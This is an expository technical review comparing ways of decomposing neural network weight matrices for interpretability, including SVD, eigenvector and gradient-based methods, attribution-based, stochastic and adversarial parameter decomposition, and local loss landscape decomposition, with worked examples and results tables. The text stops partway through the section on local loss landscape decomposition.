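# Decomposing neural network weights with gradients, eigenvectors, singular values and curvature, compared with attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition

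## Weights, activations and what it means to decompose a matrix

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could follow the steps. A network is mostly a stack of matrices with simple nonlinear functions between them. Training sets the numbers in those matrices, called weights or parameters, and they stay fixed afterward. Each matrix multiplies a vector of intermediate values, called an activation, to produce another activation. These activations change with the input.

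Most recent work in the field decomposes activations. A few smaller research programmes decompose weights instead, and they disagree about what the parts of a weight matrix are. The disagreement is partly about neural networks and partly about linear algebra.

### The matrices in a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers that follow as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream. The stream holds one vector per token position, which is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back through another. Normalisation aside, rotating the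 whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a single coordinate of the stream has no special meaning.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head has query, key, value and output weight matrices, which are easiest to study multiplied together in pairs. The QK matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$, gives the score $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$ that sets how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$. The OV matrix, $W_O W_V$, sets what the head adds at position $i$ per unit of attention to position $j$. A head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream can have thousands.

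MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers act on each position separately. One matrix maps the stream to a wider set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. A nonlinear function then acts on each neuron, and a second matrix maps the result back to the stream. Every MLP layer writes to the same stream, so the neurons far outnumber its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the MLP layers so far have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

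### Why look at the weights

The standard tool for decomposing activations is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to approximate an activation vector $a$ as a sum $\sum_i z_i d_i$ of a few directions $d_i$ from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes the coefficients $z_i$, a constraint or penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero, and training reduces the difference between the sum and $a$. Ideally, each direction, or feature, corresponds to something a person can name, such as text in French.

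Finding such a feature at layer 10, for example, doesn't show which weights built it from the activations at layer 9, or which later weights respond to it. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) argue that dictionary methods in general describe which features are present, but not how the network forms them or what they do downstream. A variant called the transcoder partly addresses this by imitating a whole layer with a sparse substitute. But the substitute has a different functional form from the layer, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes its account hard to relate to the actual parameters. In practice, they say, this makes it difficult to edit the weights with a predictable effect, or to predict what the network will do on data unlike the data under study.

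*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), mentions a dictionary of 34 million directions for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever become active. Researchers chose the dictionary's size, so neither figure is a count of the model's features. More troublingly, the survey cites a result that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

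None of this shows that weights are easier to interpret. An obvious way to read them is to compute the connection strength that the weight matrix gives between the directions of an upstream feature and a downstream one. If those directions overlap with the directions of other features, the result mixes the intended connection with interference. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which intended connections and interference overlap in size, so no threshold separates them, though the researchers who built those models labelled their report low-confidence. This is a reason to split the weights into better parts before reading them, but according to the survey, nobody has yet tested whether splitting removes the interference on a network where the interference is known.

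### One matrix, many sums

The simplest part of a matrix is an outer product $uv^\top$, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $u_i v_j$. Applied to an input $x$, it returns $(v\cdot x)\,u$. The dot product $v\cdot x$ measures how far $x$ points along $v$, and the output is $u$ scaled by that amount, so people in the field say the matrix reads along $v$ and writes along $u$. A nonzero outer product has rank one, and the rank of any matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it.

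Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

It has rank two. The laziest way to split it is by columns:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, starts by asking which input of length one $W$ stretches the most. Here it is $v_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which $W$ sends to a vector of length $\sigma_1=\sqrt{45}\approx6.7$ in the direction $u_1=(1,3)/\sqrt{10}$. At right angles to $v_1$ lies $v_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which comes out with length $\sigma_2=\sqrt5\approx2.2$ in the direction $u_2=(3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$, itself at right angles to $u_1$. The lengths are the singular values, and the split is

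$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of $W$ sum to 50, and the larger piece accounts for 45 of that total. No other rank-one matrix is closer to $W$. The two column pieces account for 25 each, so the split by columns gives no reason to call one piece more important.

Eigenvectors give yet another answer. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, $Wp=\lambda p$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For this $W$ they are $(0,1)$ with eigenvalue 5 and $(1,-2)$ with eigenvalue 3, which are not at right angles, and they yield

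$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\10&5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\-6&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Notice the 10 and the −6, which mostly cancel to leave the 4 in $W$. Eigenvectors behave much better when the matrix is symmetric. In that case one can always choose them at right angles to one another, the eigenvalues are real, and the matrix equals $\sum_i\lambda_i v_iv_i^\top$. Symmetric matrices come up whenever a quantity is a quadratic form, $x^\top Qx$, since the expansion turns it into $\sum_i\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x)^2$, a weighted sum of squares with no cross terms. The squared length of $Wx$ is an example. Its matrix is

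$$Q=W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}25&20\\20&25\end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvectors of $Q$ are $v_1$ and $v_2$ again, with eigenvalues 45 and 5, the squares of the singular values.

All three splits of $W$ come out of one formula. Choose any invertible matrix $M$, write $m_i$ for its columns and $n_i^\top$ for the rows of $M^{-1}$, and

$$W=WMM^{-1}=\sum_i (Wm_i)\,n_i^\top.$$

Setting $M$ to the identity splits $W$ into its columns, the singular vectors $v_1,v_2$ give the SVD, and the eigenvectors give the eigenvector split. Every other $M$ gives a decomposition too, so there are infinitely many. The number of parts can also vary. Three unit vectors $e_1,e_2,e_3$ in the plane at 120 degrees to one another satisfy $\tfrac23\sum_k e_ke_k^\top=I$, so $W=\tfrac23\sum_k(We_k)\,e_k^\top$, which splits a rank-two matrix into three parts. Larger sets of vectors give sums with more terms.

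Each of these sums equals $W$ exactly, so no measurement on the intact network can distinguish them. They differ in which parts contribute to the output for a given input. For $x=(1,0)$, only one part of the column split contributes, while both SVD parts do, giving $(1.5,4.5)$ and $(1.5,-0.5)$. For $x=(1,1)$, both column parts contribute but only one SVD part does. The column split would give the shorter description if a network received only multiples of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the SVD would if it received only multiples of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, even though the weights are the same in both cases.

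A whole network can also be split in infinitely many ways. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but still bad, because it is far too long and its units respond to unrelated things. Since accuracy is easy to achieve, every method of weight decomposition needs a further rule for choosing among the splits that reproduce the weights. The research programmes disagree about which rule to use and what evidence could justify it.

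### Gradients and curvature

Some of the rules use calculus. A loss $L$ is a number that measures how far an output is from a target, and the gradient of $L$ with respect to $W$ is a matrix of the same shape as $W$ whose entries give the rate at which $L$ changes as each weight changes. For a single input vector $x$, this gradient is an outer product, $g\,x^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the output $Wx$. With the loss $L=\tfrac12\lVert Wx-y\rVert^2$, the input $x=(1,0)$ and the target $y=(2,4)$, the output is $(3,4)$, so $g=(1,0)$ and the gradient is 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. Its second column is zero because the second entry of $x$ is zero. The gradient therefore depends on the input, and comparing gradients across inputs gives some information about which weights the network uses for each input. For a network with many matrices, it is convenient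 to join all the weights into one long vector, which is a point in parameter space. The gradient is then a direction in that space.

The gradient describes only the slope, and at the end of training the slope averaged over the training data is close to zero. The next term in the expansion of the loss is the second derivative, or curvature. Moving the weights by a small step $\Delta$ changes the loss by about $\nabla L\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of all second derivatives. In the example above the curvature term is $\tfrac12\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$ (with $\Delta$ written as a matrix), so changes to the first column increase this term, while changes to the second column leave the loss the same, however large they are. Researchers call the existence of directions that don't affect the loss degeneracy. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in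 *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, start from the view that large models are highly degenerate over their whole training data, and hypothesize that on any subset of the data there are even more such directions.

### Superposition

The number of parts is an interesting question because networks apparently store more features than they have dimensions. This is called superposition, and it works by letting the features' directions overlap. The standard illustration is a model that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained on artificial data in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

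In its smallest version the input $x$ has five entries, each of which counts as a feature. An entry is zero with some probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ with two rows and five columns squeezes the input into two hidden dimensions, and its transpose expands it again:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training minimises $\sum_i I_i(x_i-x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden plane, and a plane can contain at most two mutually perpendicular directions. When inputs are dense, the trained model represents the two most important features on separate axes and drops the other three. When entries are zero 80% of the time, it represents four features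 as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

An idealised pentagon, with all columns of length one, shows how this can work. If only the first feature is on, with value 1, then $W^\top h$ is about $(1,\,0.31,\,-0.81,\,-0.81,\,0.31)$. The ReLU removes the negative values, and an offset of −0.31 removes the remaining interference but also lowers the correct output to 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are on, each with value 1, the same offset leaves both of their outputs at zero, and the absent feature between them comes out at 0.31. The scheme fails badly on such inputs but works overall because they are rare. At 90% sparsity, only about 8% of inputs have two or more features on. The nonlinearity is also essential. Shi and colleagues show that for two sparse features in one dimension, a ReLU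 decoder can recover both almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Braun and colleagues argue that the parts of this $W$ are its five columns, each written as an outer product $W_{:,c}\,e_c^\top$, where $e_c$ is the input with only feature $c$ on. The five parts sum to $W$, each has rank one, and for an input with one active feature, the matching part alone produces nearly the same output. An SVD gives at most two parts. For an exact regular pentagon, those two aren't unique, because the singular values are equal and any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane will work. Several of the methods compared here were tested early on this model because it has a plausible right answer to check against.

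### The rules to be compared

One family of methods splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, chosen so that as many parts as possible can be removed on any given input without changing the output. Removing a part, wholly or partly, to see whether the output changes is called ablation. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from Braun and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate which parts are needed for a given input. Its successors test this directly by ablating parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses random ablations, and the adversarial version of 2026 uses ablations chosen to damage the output.

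Local loss landscape decomposition (Chrisman et al.) looks for directions in parameter space such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient on any given input. It decomposes gradients rather than weight values, so its directions need not add up to the weights.

Pearce and colleagues instead change the network to use bilinear layers, in which any chosen output is exactly a quadratic form in the input. They take the eigenvectors of that form as the parts, which requires no input data. The SVD splits attention matrices into orthogonal pieces, ordered from largest to smallest, and also needs only the weights. Curvature methods rank directions in parameter space by how sharply the loss, or the model's output distribution, changes when the parameters move along them.

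## Parameter decomposition by ablation: the attribution-based, stochastic and adversarial methods

Training changes a single vector that holds all of a network's weights. Braun and colleagues take this as a reason to look for the network's mechanisms in the same space. In their view, each mechanism is a vector in parameter space, and the network's weight vector is the sum of its mechanisms. Their example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may sit in many neurons and several layers, but a single vector in parameter space implements the fact. Subtracting that vector from the weights would change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

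Under this definition, a mechanism doesn't have to match a single component of the architecture. A vector in parameter space can include part of a neuron, several attention heads, or a few weights in each of ten layers.

Braun and colleagues want a decomposition to be faithful, minimal and simple. A faithful decomposition sums to the original weights. In a minimal one, the network needs as few of the vectors as possible on any given input, and in a simple one, each vector involves as little computational machinery as possible. To make the last two precise, they use the principle of minimum description length, according to which the best account of something is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Describing what the network did on an input then means listing the components it used, at a cost of

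$$\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

bits. Here $C$ is the number of components, so $\log_2 C$ bits are enough to name one of them, $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits for each rank-one piece inside the component.

Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and $\alpha$ is 8. Two rank-one pieces that always act together take 36 bits per input as separate components and 26 bits as one rank-two component, so they belong together. If each piece acts on two inputs and they share only one, separate components take 72 bits over the three inputs and a merged component takes 78, so the pieces should stay separate. $\alpha$ sets how finely the method divides the network. At zero, everything merges back into the original weight vector, and as $\alpha$ grows without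 limit, every component ends up with rank one.

### Attribution-based decomposition

Gradient descent can't minimise a count or a rank directly. APD, from January 2025, uses approximations. It sets up trainable components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each as large as the whole network. At every training step it runs the original network on an input $x$ and computes the gradient of each output $f_o$ with respect to the weights. The dot product of this gradient with $P_c$ estimates how much the output would change without $P_c$. APD combines the estimates for all $d$ outputs into one attribution per component:

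$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}.$$

It then keeps the $k$ components with the largest attributions and runs the network again with their sum as its weights. A loss penalises any difference between the two outputs. In practice $k$ is an average over a batch of inputs, so one input may have three active components and another none.

The earlier matrix $W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ shows which decompositions this rewards. On the input $(1,0)$, its two column parts have attributions of about 3.5 and 0, and its two SVD parts have attributions of about 3.4 and 1.1. With $k=1$, the column split reproduces the correct output, $(3,4)$, while the SVD split gives $(1.5,4.5)$. Training on inputs like this would push the components toward the columns.

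APD also needs a stand-in for rank. It penalises $\sum|\lambda|^p$, where the $\lambda$ are the singular values of the active components' matrices and $p$ lies between 0 and 1. With $p=\tfrac12$, singular values of 1 and 0 cost 1, while two singular values of 0.5 cost about 1.41, so training favours matrices with few nonzero singular values. The full loss is

$$\Big\lVert\theta^*-\sum_cP_c\Big\rVert^2+\beta\,D\big(f(x|\theta^*),f(x|\kappa(x))\big)+\alpha\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p,$$

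where $\theta^*$ is the original weight vector, $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the selected components, and $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are.

On the toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions, APD found the five columns of $W$. The directions were almost exactly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 between a column and its best match, but the lengths were only about 0.89 of the correct values. Braun and colleagues suspect that the rank penalty, which shrinks singular values as well as eliminating them, conflicts with the loss on the second run.

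Braun and colleagues' second test of APD used a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. The network has 50 neurons and learns to output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs, each nonzero only 1% of the time. The trained network spreads each function over several neurons, but APD still found a component for every function. To check the components, the researchers removed half of them at random. The error usually stayed low when they kept the components for the active inputs, and rose sharply when they removed those too. Some components also contained part of a second function, so removing them raised the error whenever that function's input was active.

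In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues, who had also worked on APD, listed three faults that make the method impractical for larger models. One is that every component is as large as the network, so a thousand components take a thousand times the network's memory.

Another is the choice of $k$, which has to match the number of mechanisms the network uses on an average input. In the 100-function model, that number is known to be 1 because the researchers designed the data. Braun and colleagues still set $k$ to 1.28, so that a batch would rarely have more active inputs than active components. The surplus led APD to spread some functions over several components. For a language model, nobody knows the right number in advance.

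APD's remaining fault is that it relies on attributions, and if these are wrong, it trains the wrong components. It uses a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, to predict the effect of removing a component entirely. This prediction can be badly wrong when, for example, an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one position. Slightly lowering that position's score changes almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero, but removing the score could make the head attend elsewhere.

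### Stochastic decomposition

SPD does without full-size components. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents,

$$W^l\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^\top,$$

where $C$ can be larger than the rank of the matrix. A rank-one piece of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix takes 2,000 numbers to store instead of a million. Because every piece has rank one from the start, SPD also has no need for the rank penalty. If several subcomponents always act together, a later step can group them into a full component.

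SPD replaces attributions with a number $g^l_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, the causal importance of a subcomponent on an input. A value of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output, while 1 means that it has to stay as it is. Computing these values directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains a small neural network for each subcomponent to predict them from the dot product of $V^l_c$ with the activation that enters the matrix.

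Random ablations keep the predictions honest. For each subcomponent, SPD draws a number $r^l_c$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and builds new weights from it:

$$m^l_c=g^l_c(x)+\big(1-g^l_c(x)\big)\,r^l_c,\qquad W'^{\,l}=\sum_c m^l_c\,U^l_c\,(V^l_c)^\top.$$

The mask $m^l_c$ is therefore a random number between $g$ and 1. A subcomponent with $g=1$ always keeps its full strength, and one with $g=0$ can end up anywhere between absent and intact. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

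$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac1N\sum_l\Big\lVert W^l-\sum_cU^l_c(V^l_c)^\top\Big\rVert^2,$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{stochastic}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\big(f(x|W'^{(s)}),\,f(x|W)\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{layerwise}}=\frac1{LS}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{s=1}^{S}D\big(f(x|W^1,\dots,W'^{\,l,(s)},\dots,W^L),\,f(x|W)\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}=\sum_{l,c}|g^l_c(x)|^p.$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $L$ is the number of matrices, and $S$ is the number of random draws. One draw turned out to be enough. The layerwise loss masks one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.

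The importance loss pushes every $g$ toward zero. If the network doesn't need a subcomponent on some input, its $g$ can fall to zero without increasing the output error. If the network does need it, lowering $g$ lets the random masks weaken the subcomponent, and the output error grows until $g$ stops falling.

The random amounts matter when subcomponents cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed all the apparently unneeded subcomponents together could treat both as unimportant. Random masks will usually weaken one more than the other, which changes the output, so both need a high $g$.

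SPD also avoids most of APD's shrinkage, since its penalty applies to $g$ and doesn't reduce the size of $U$ and $V$. If the penalty pulls a $g$ that should be 1 down to 0.95, the worst a mask can do is weaken the subcomponent by 5%. The scores on the toy model of superposition reflect this:

| Toy model of superposition | APD: cosine similarity | APD: length ratio | SPD: cosine similarity | SPD: length ratio |
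|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Bushnaq and colleagues then made the model harder to decompose by inserting an identity matrix between the two halves of the network. This matrix passes every hidden activation through unchanged, so the network needs all of it on every input. In the small version, SPD found seven subcomponents of noticeable size, five for the columns of $W$ and two that add up to the identity matrix. APD failed on this model.

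APD and SPD decompose the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions differently. Both split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the neurons' output matrix into about 100 parts. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that tend to be active together whichever function is in use, which amounts to a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD's decomposition is correct and that APD's differs because of a poor choice of $k$. They point out that SPD's parts don't mix in secondary functions and match the original network's weights more closely.

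Those arguments are reasonable, but the output matrix has no known correct decomposition, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they were originally unsure which of the two answers was correct. SPD's answer also depends on the weight of the importance loss. The output matrix splits into roughly one subcomponent per function when that weight is too high, which is close to what APD found. They reject this setting because the causal importances fall far below 1 and the reconstruction errors are high. They say that any penalty above zero would give the right decomposition in an ideal case without noise. With real networks, someone has to decide how much error is acceptable, and the number of parts can depend on that decision.

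SPD also worked when Bushnaq and colleagues spread the neurons over two or three layers, although the results varied with the random starting point. APD had struggled with more than two layers.

### Two small transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) extended SPD to transformers. This required changing how the method predicts causal importance. If the word "bank" occurs twice in a sentence, a predictor that processes each position separately may have to give both occurrences the same importance, even if only the later one affects the next word. Christensen and Smith added a small attention network so that the predictor could take other positions into account.

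Their first target was a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers. In each training sequence a special token appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. In the first layer, the token after the special one can attend back to it and record what came before. In the second layer, the final token can then find the position with that record and copy its token. This mechanism is called an induction head. SPD recovered it with one subcomponent in each of five of the six decomposed matrices. The value matrix in the second layer used 11, about five of them at a time, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

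The decomposed model's outputs were nearly identical to the original's. Its attention patterns matched well in the second layer (divergence 0.002) but much less well in the first (0.385). Only the final token counted toward the loss, which put little pressure on SPD to preserve attention at positions that don't affect the answer.

The second target, GPT-2 small, is a real language model, but Christensen and Smith decomposed it on only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. A few in the first MLP layer were active only on the athletes' names, and suppressing those directions in the original model made it much less likely to name the right sport. When prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still output Tiger Woods. This shows that SPD can find directions with narrow effects, but two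 sentences are too few to show much about how the subcomponents divide up the model as a whole. Christensen and Smith also noticed that, with so little data, the decomposition can use the many idle subcomponents to build a smaller circuit that the original model doesn't contain. They added losses that mask random subsets of the layers to discourage this.

### Adversarial decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues introduced VPD in April 2026. It is the first method in the family to decompose nearly all of a language model, leaving out only the embedding and unembedding matrices.

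VPD's main addition is a second set of masks, found by gradient ascent, because random masks almost never find the worst case. Suppose the output breaks only when 20 particular subcomponents, all with $g=0$, fall below a tenth of their strength at once. Independent uniform draws will produce that combination about once in $10^{20}$ tries. VPD keeps the random masks but also adjusts each mask in the second set within its permitted range, from $g$ to 1, to maximise the output error. Training then reduces that error. Passing this test would mean that the supposedly unneeded subcomponents are harmless in any combination, which would also rule out decompositions that merely memorise the training data. VPD passes only in part, since longer searches still find masks that severely disrupt the output.

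The other addition is a penalty on how often a subcomponent is active. Rank one turns out to be a weaker guarantee of simplicity than it looks. If two mechanisms write in the same direction $u$ but read along different directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, their sum is $uv_1^\top+uv_2^\top=u(v_1+v_2)^\top$, which still has rank one. As long as the two mechanisms are never active on the same input, the importance loss is the same whether they are separate or merged. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers in some VPD decompositions, where a subcomponent did one job when the activation pointed strongly along its read direction and an unrelated job when it pointed the opposite way. The frequency loss makes merging expensive:

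$$\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}=\frac1{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c}|g^l_{b,t,c}|^p\,\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{b',t'}|g^l_{b',t',c}|^p\Big),$$

where $b$ runs over the $B$ sequences in a batch and $t$ over the $T$ positions in each. Two subcomponents with $g=1$ at 100 positions each contribute about 1,332 to the sum. A single one that does both jobs, with $g=1$ at 200 positions, contributes about 1,530.

VPD also makes two smaller changes. First, a transformer now predicts the causal importances from the activations of all layers together. Second, the difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, $\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_cU^l_c(V^l_c)^\top$, becomes an extra part, so the parts always sum exactly to the original matrix. This remainder always has a causal importance of 0, and a further loss keeps it small.

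The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed alive, meaning that their average causal importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 subcomponents, or 2.1% of those alive, had a causal importance above zero at a given position. The first layer has 3,709 alive subcomponents, while the second has only 848.

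The 24 matrices can have a combined rank of up to 18,432, well above the number of alive subcomponents. If the matrices are close to full rank, as trained matrices usually are, the alive subcomponents can't sum to them, so a good part of the weights must lie in the remainder or in subcomponents that the model almost never needs.

How well the decomposition reproduces the model depends on which subcomponents stay on. The table gives the model's prediction loss on held-out text with $\Delta$ left out, and the share of its original training compute that the model had used when it first reached that loss.

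| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks between $g$ and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| All, scaled by $g$ | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.94 is for the model running on 205 subcomponents per position. With only those subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training, so the parts that VPD counts as unneeded still contribute something together. Few comparable results are available. Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, but the two models may have used their training compute very differently.

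They also compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder on the model's MLP layers. When each method trained on its usual objective, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. The advantage disappeared when all of them trained on the same objectives, although the transcoders then did worse than VPD under evaluations that differed from their training. To measure the parts' coherence, the researchers showed a language model several inputs on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features once they ignored causal importances below 0.1. As a small demonstration of editing, the researchers changed the decomposed model's emoticon predictions by altering the write direction of one subcomponent.

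Braun and colleagues described mechanisms that can extend over many matrices, whereas each VPD subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single matrix. A clustering step can join subcomponents into larger components, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it because the individual subcomponents were usually interpretable. Most of their analysis therefore concerns individual subcomponents, though many of those in attention matrices extend over several heads.

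### What these methods assume

- A network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted, since a network that always used everything would have no separable parts.
- Mechanisms add up in parameter space, and the network keeps working when any mixture of the unneeded ones is missing.
- To find out whether a network uses a part, one should scale the part down, as far as zero, and look at the final output. The effect of a very small change isn't enough.
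- Low rank and infrequent use indicate simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues call these proxies and say that no principled measure exists yet. Rank also depends on how a network divides into matrices, so a computation spread over three layers can count as more complex than the same computation in one.
- Parts can overlap in direction, and a matrix can have more of them than its rank.
- The inputs used for the decomposition cover what the network does. A part that never matters on those inputs looks unneeded even if it matters elsewhere.

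## Local loss landscape decomposition: finding circuits by reconstructing gradients

Chrisman and colleagues study how a network responds to small changes in its weights, whereas ablation shows what it does without one of its parts. They treat a circuit as a direction in parameter space that strongly affects the output on some inputs and barely affects it on others. Their method, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), learns a set of these directions, which they call subnetworks.

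Chrisman and colleagues assume that much of a network is unused on any given input. Changing unused weights doesn't change the output, so the gradient for that input is zero along those directions, and the rest of the gradient should come from the circuits in use. If a limited set of directions can reconstruct the gradient for every input, using only a few at a time, those directions are good candidates for the circuits. The argument also requires the effects of tiny weight changes to approximate those of larger ones, which they describe as a somewhat surprising fact about current models.

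### Why L3D needs a reference output

A gradient is always the gradient of some number, and the obvious number doesn't work here. Suppose $D$ measures how far the network's output has moved from its current value. At the trained weights $D$ is zero, and it can never be negative, so the weights sit at a minimum and the gradient is zero for every input. (Curvature methods get around this by using the second derivative, which needn't be zero.)

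L3D therefore compares the output with a different one, the reference $y_r$, and uses the gradient

$$\nabla_W D\big(f(x_i,W),\,y_r\big)\Big|_{W=W_0},$$

where $W_0$ is the trained weights. For networks that output probabilities, $D$ is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the toy models it is a normalised squared error.

The choice of reference determines which change in the output the gradient describes. With plain squared error, the gradient is

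$$2\sum_o\big(f_o(x_i)-y_{r,o}\big)\,\nabla_W f_o(x_i),$$

where $o$ runs over the outputs. Any output on which the network and the reference agree contributes nothing. For example, suppose a language model expects "a" after "Once upon", while the reference expects "floor". The gradient then picks out the weights that would shift the prediction from one word toward the other.

Chrisman and colleagues considered three kinds of reference output, none of which requires labels. A uniform output, with the same value everywhere, doesn't reflect the network's normal outputs and favours subnetworks that affect unusually high or low values. The mean output over the training data is more realistic, but averaging can erase correlations between outputs, and the result may not resemble anything the network produces. They chose the output for another, randomly picked input, which keeps the natural structure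 of the outputs but makes the gradients noisier and could slow training. In early prototypes all three gave reasonable results on toy models, although the researchers didn't test this rigorously.

### Learning the subnetworks

L3D learns two matrices. $V^{\text{in}}$ has one row per subnetwork, and $V^{\text{out}}$ has one column per subnetwork. They work like the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder, with gradients in place of activations. One training step goes like this:

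1. Take a batch of inputs and pair each one with a random reference output.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_W D$ for each pair.
3. Multiply each gradient by $V^{\text{in}}$, which gives one coefficient per subnetwork.
4. Across the whole batch, keep the fraction $k$ of coefficients with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero.
5. Multiply by $V^{\text{out}}$ to turn the remaining coefficients back into approximate gradients, $\hat\nabla_W D$.
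6. Adjust both matrices to reduce the error below, and rescale each column of $V^{\text{out}}$ to length one.

$$L=\frac{\lVert\nabla_W D-\hat\nabla_W D\rVert_2}{\lVert\nabla_W D\rVert_2}$$

An error of 0.4 means that the missing part of the gradient is 40% as long as the gradient itself.

Chrisman and colleagues set $k$ to 0.1 for all their toy models and for the language model. With 100 subnetworks and a batch of 32 inputs, L3D keeps 320 of the 3,200 coefficients. That is an average of ten per input, but one input may get twenty and another only two. This selection makes some directions better than others, because without it any set of directions that spans the same space could reconstruct the gradients equally well.

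Like an APD component, a subnetwork can extend over every matrix that L3D decomposes, so it would be costly to store in full. L3D saves memory with a low-rank form called the Tucker decomposition. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the subnetwork's share is

$$A\,G\,B^\top,$$

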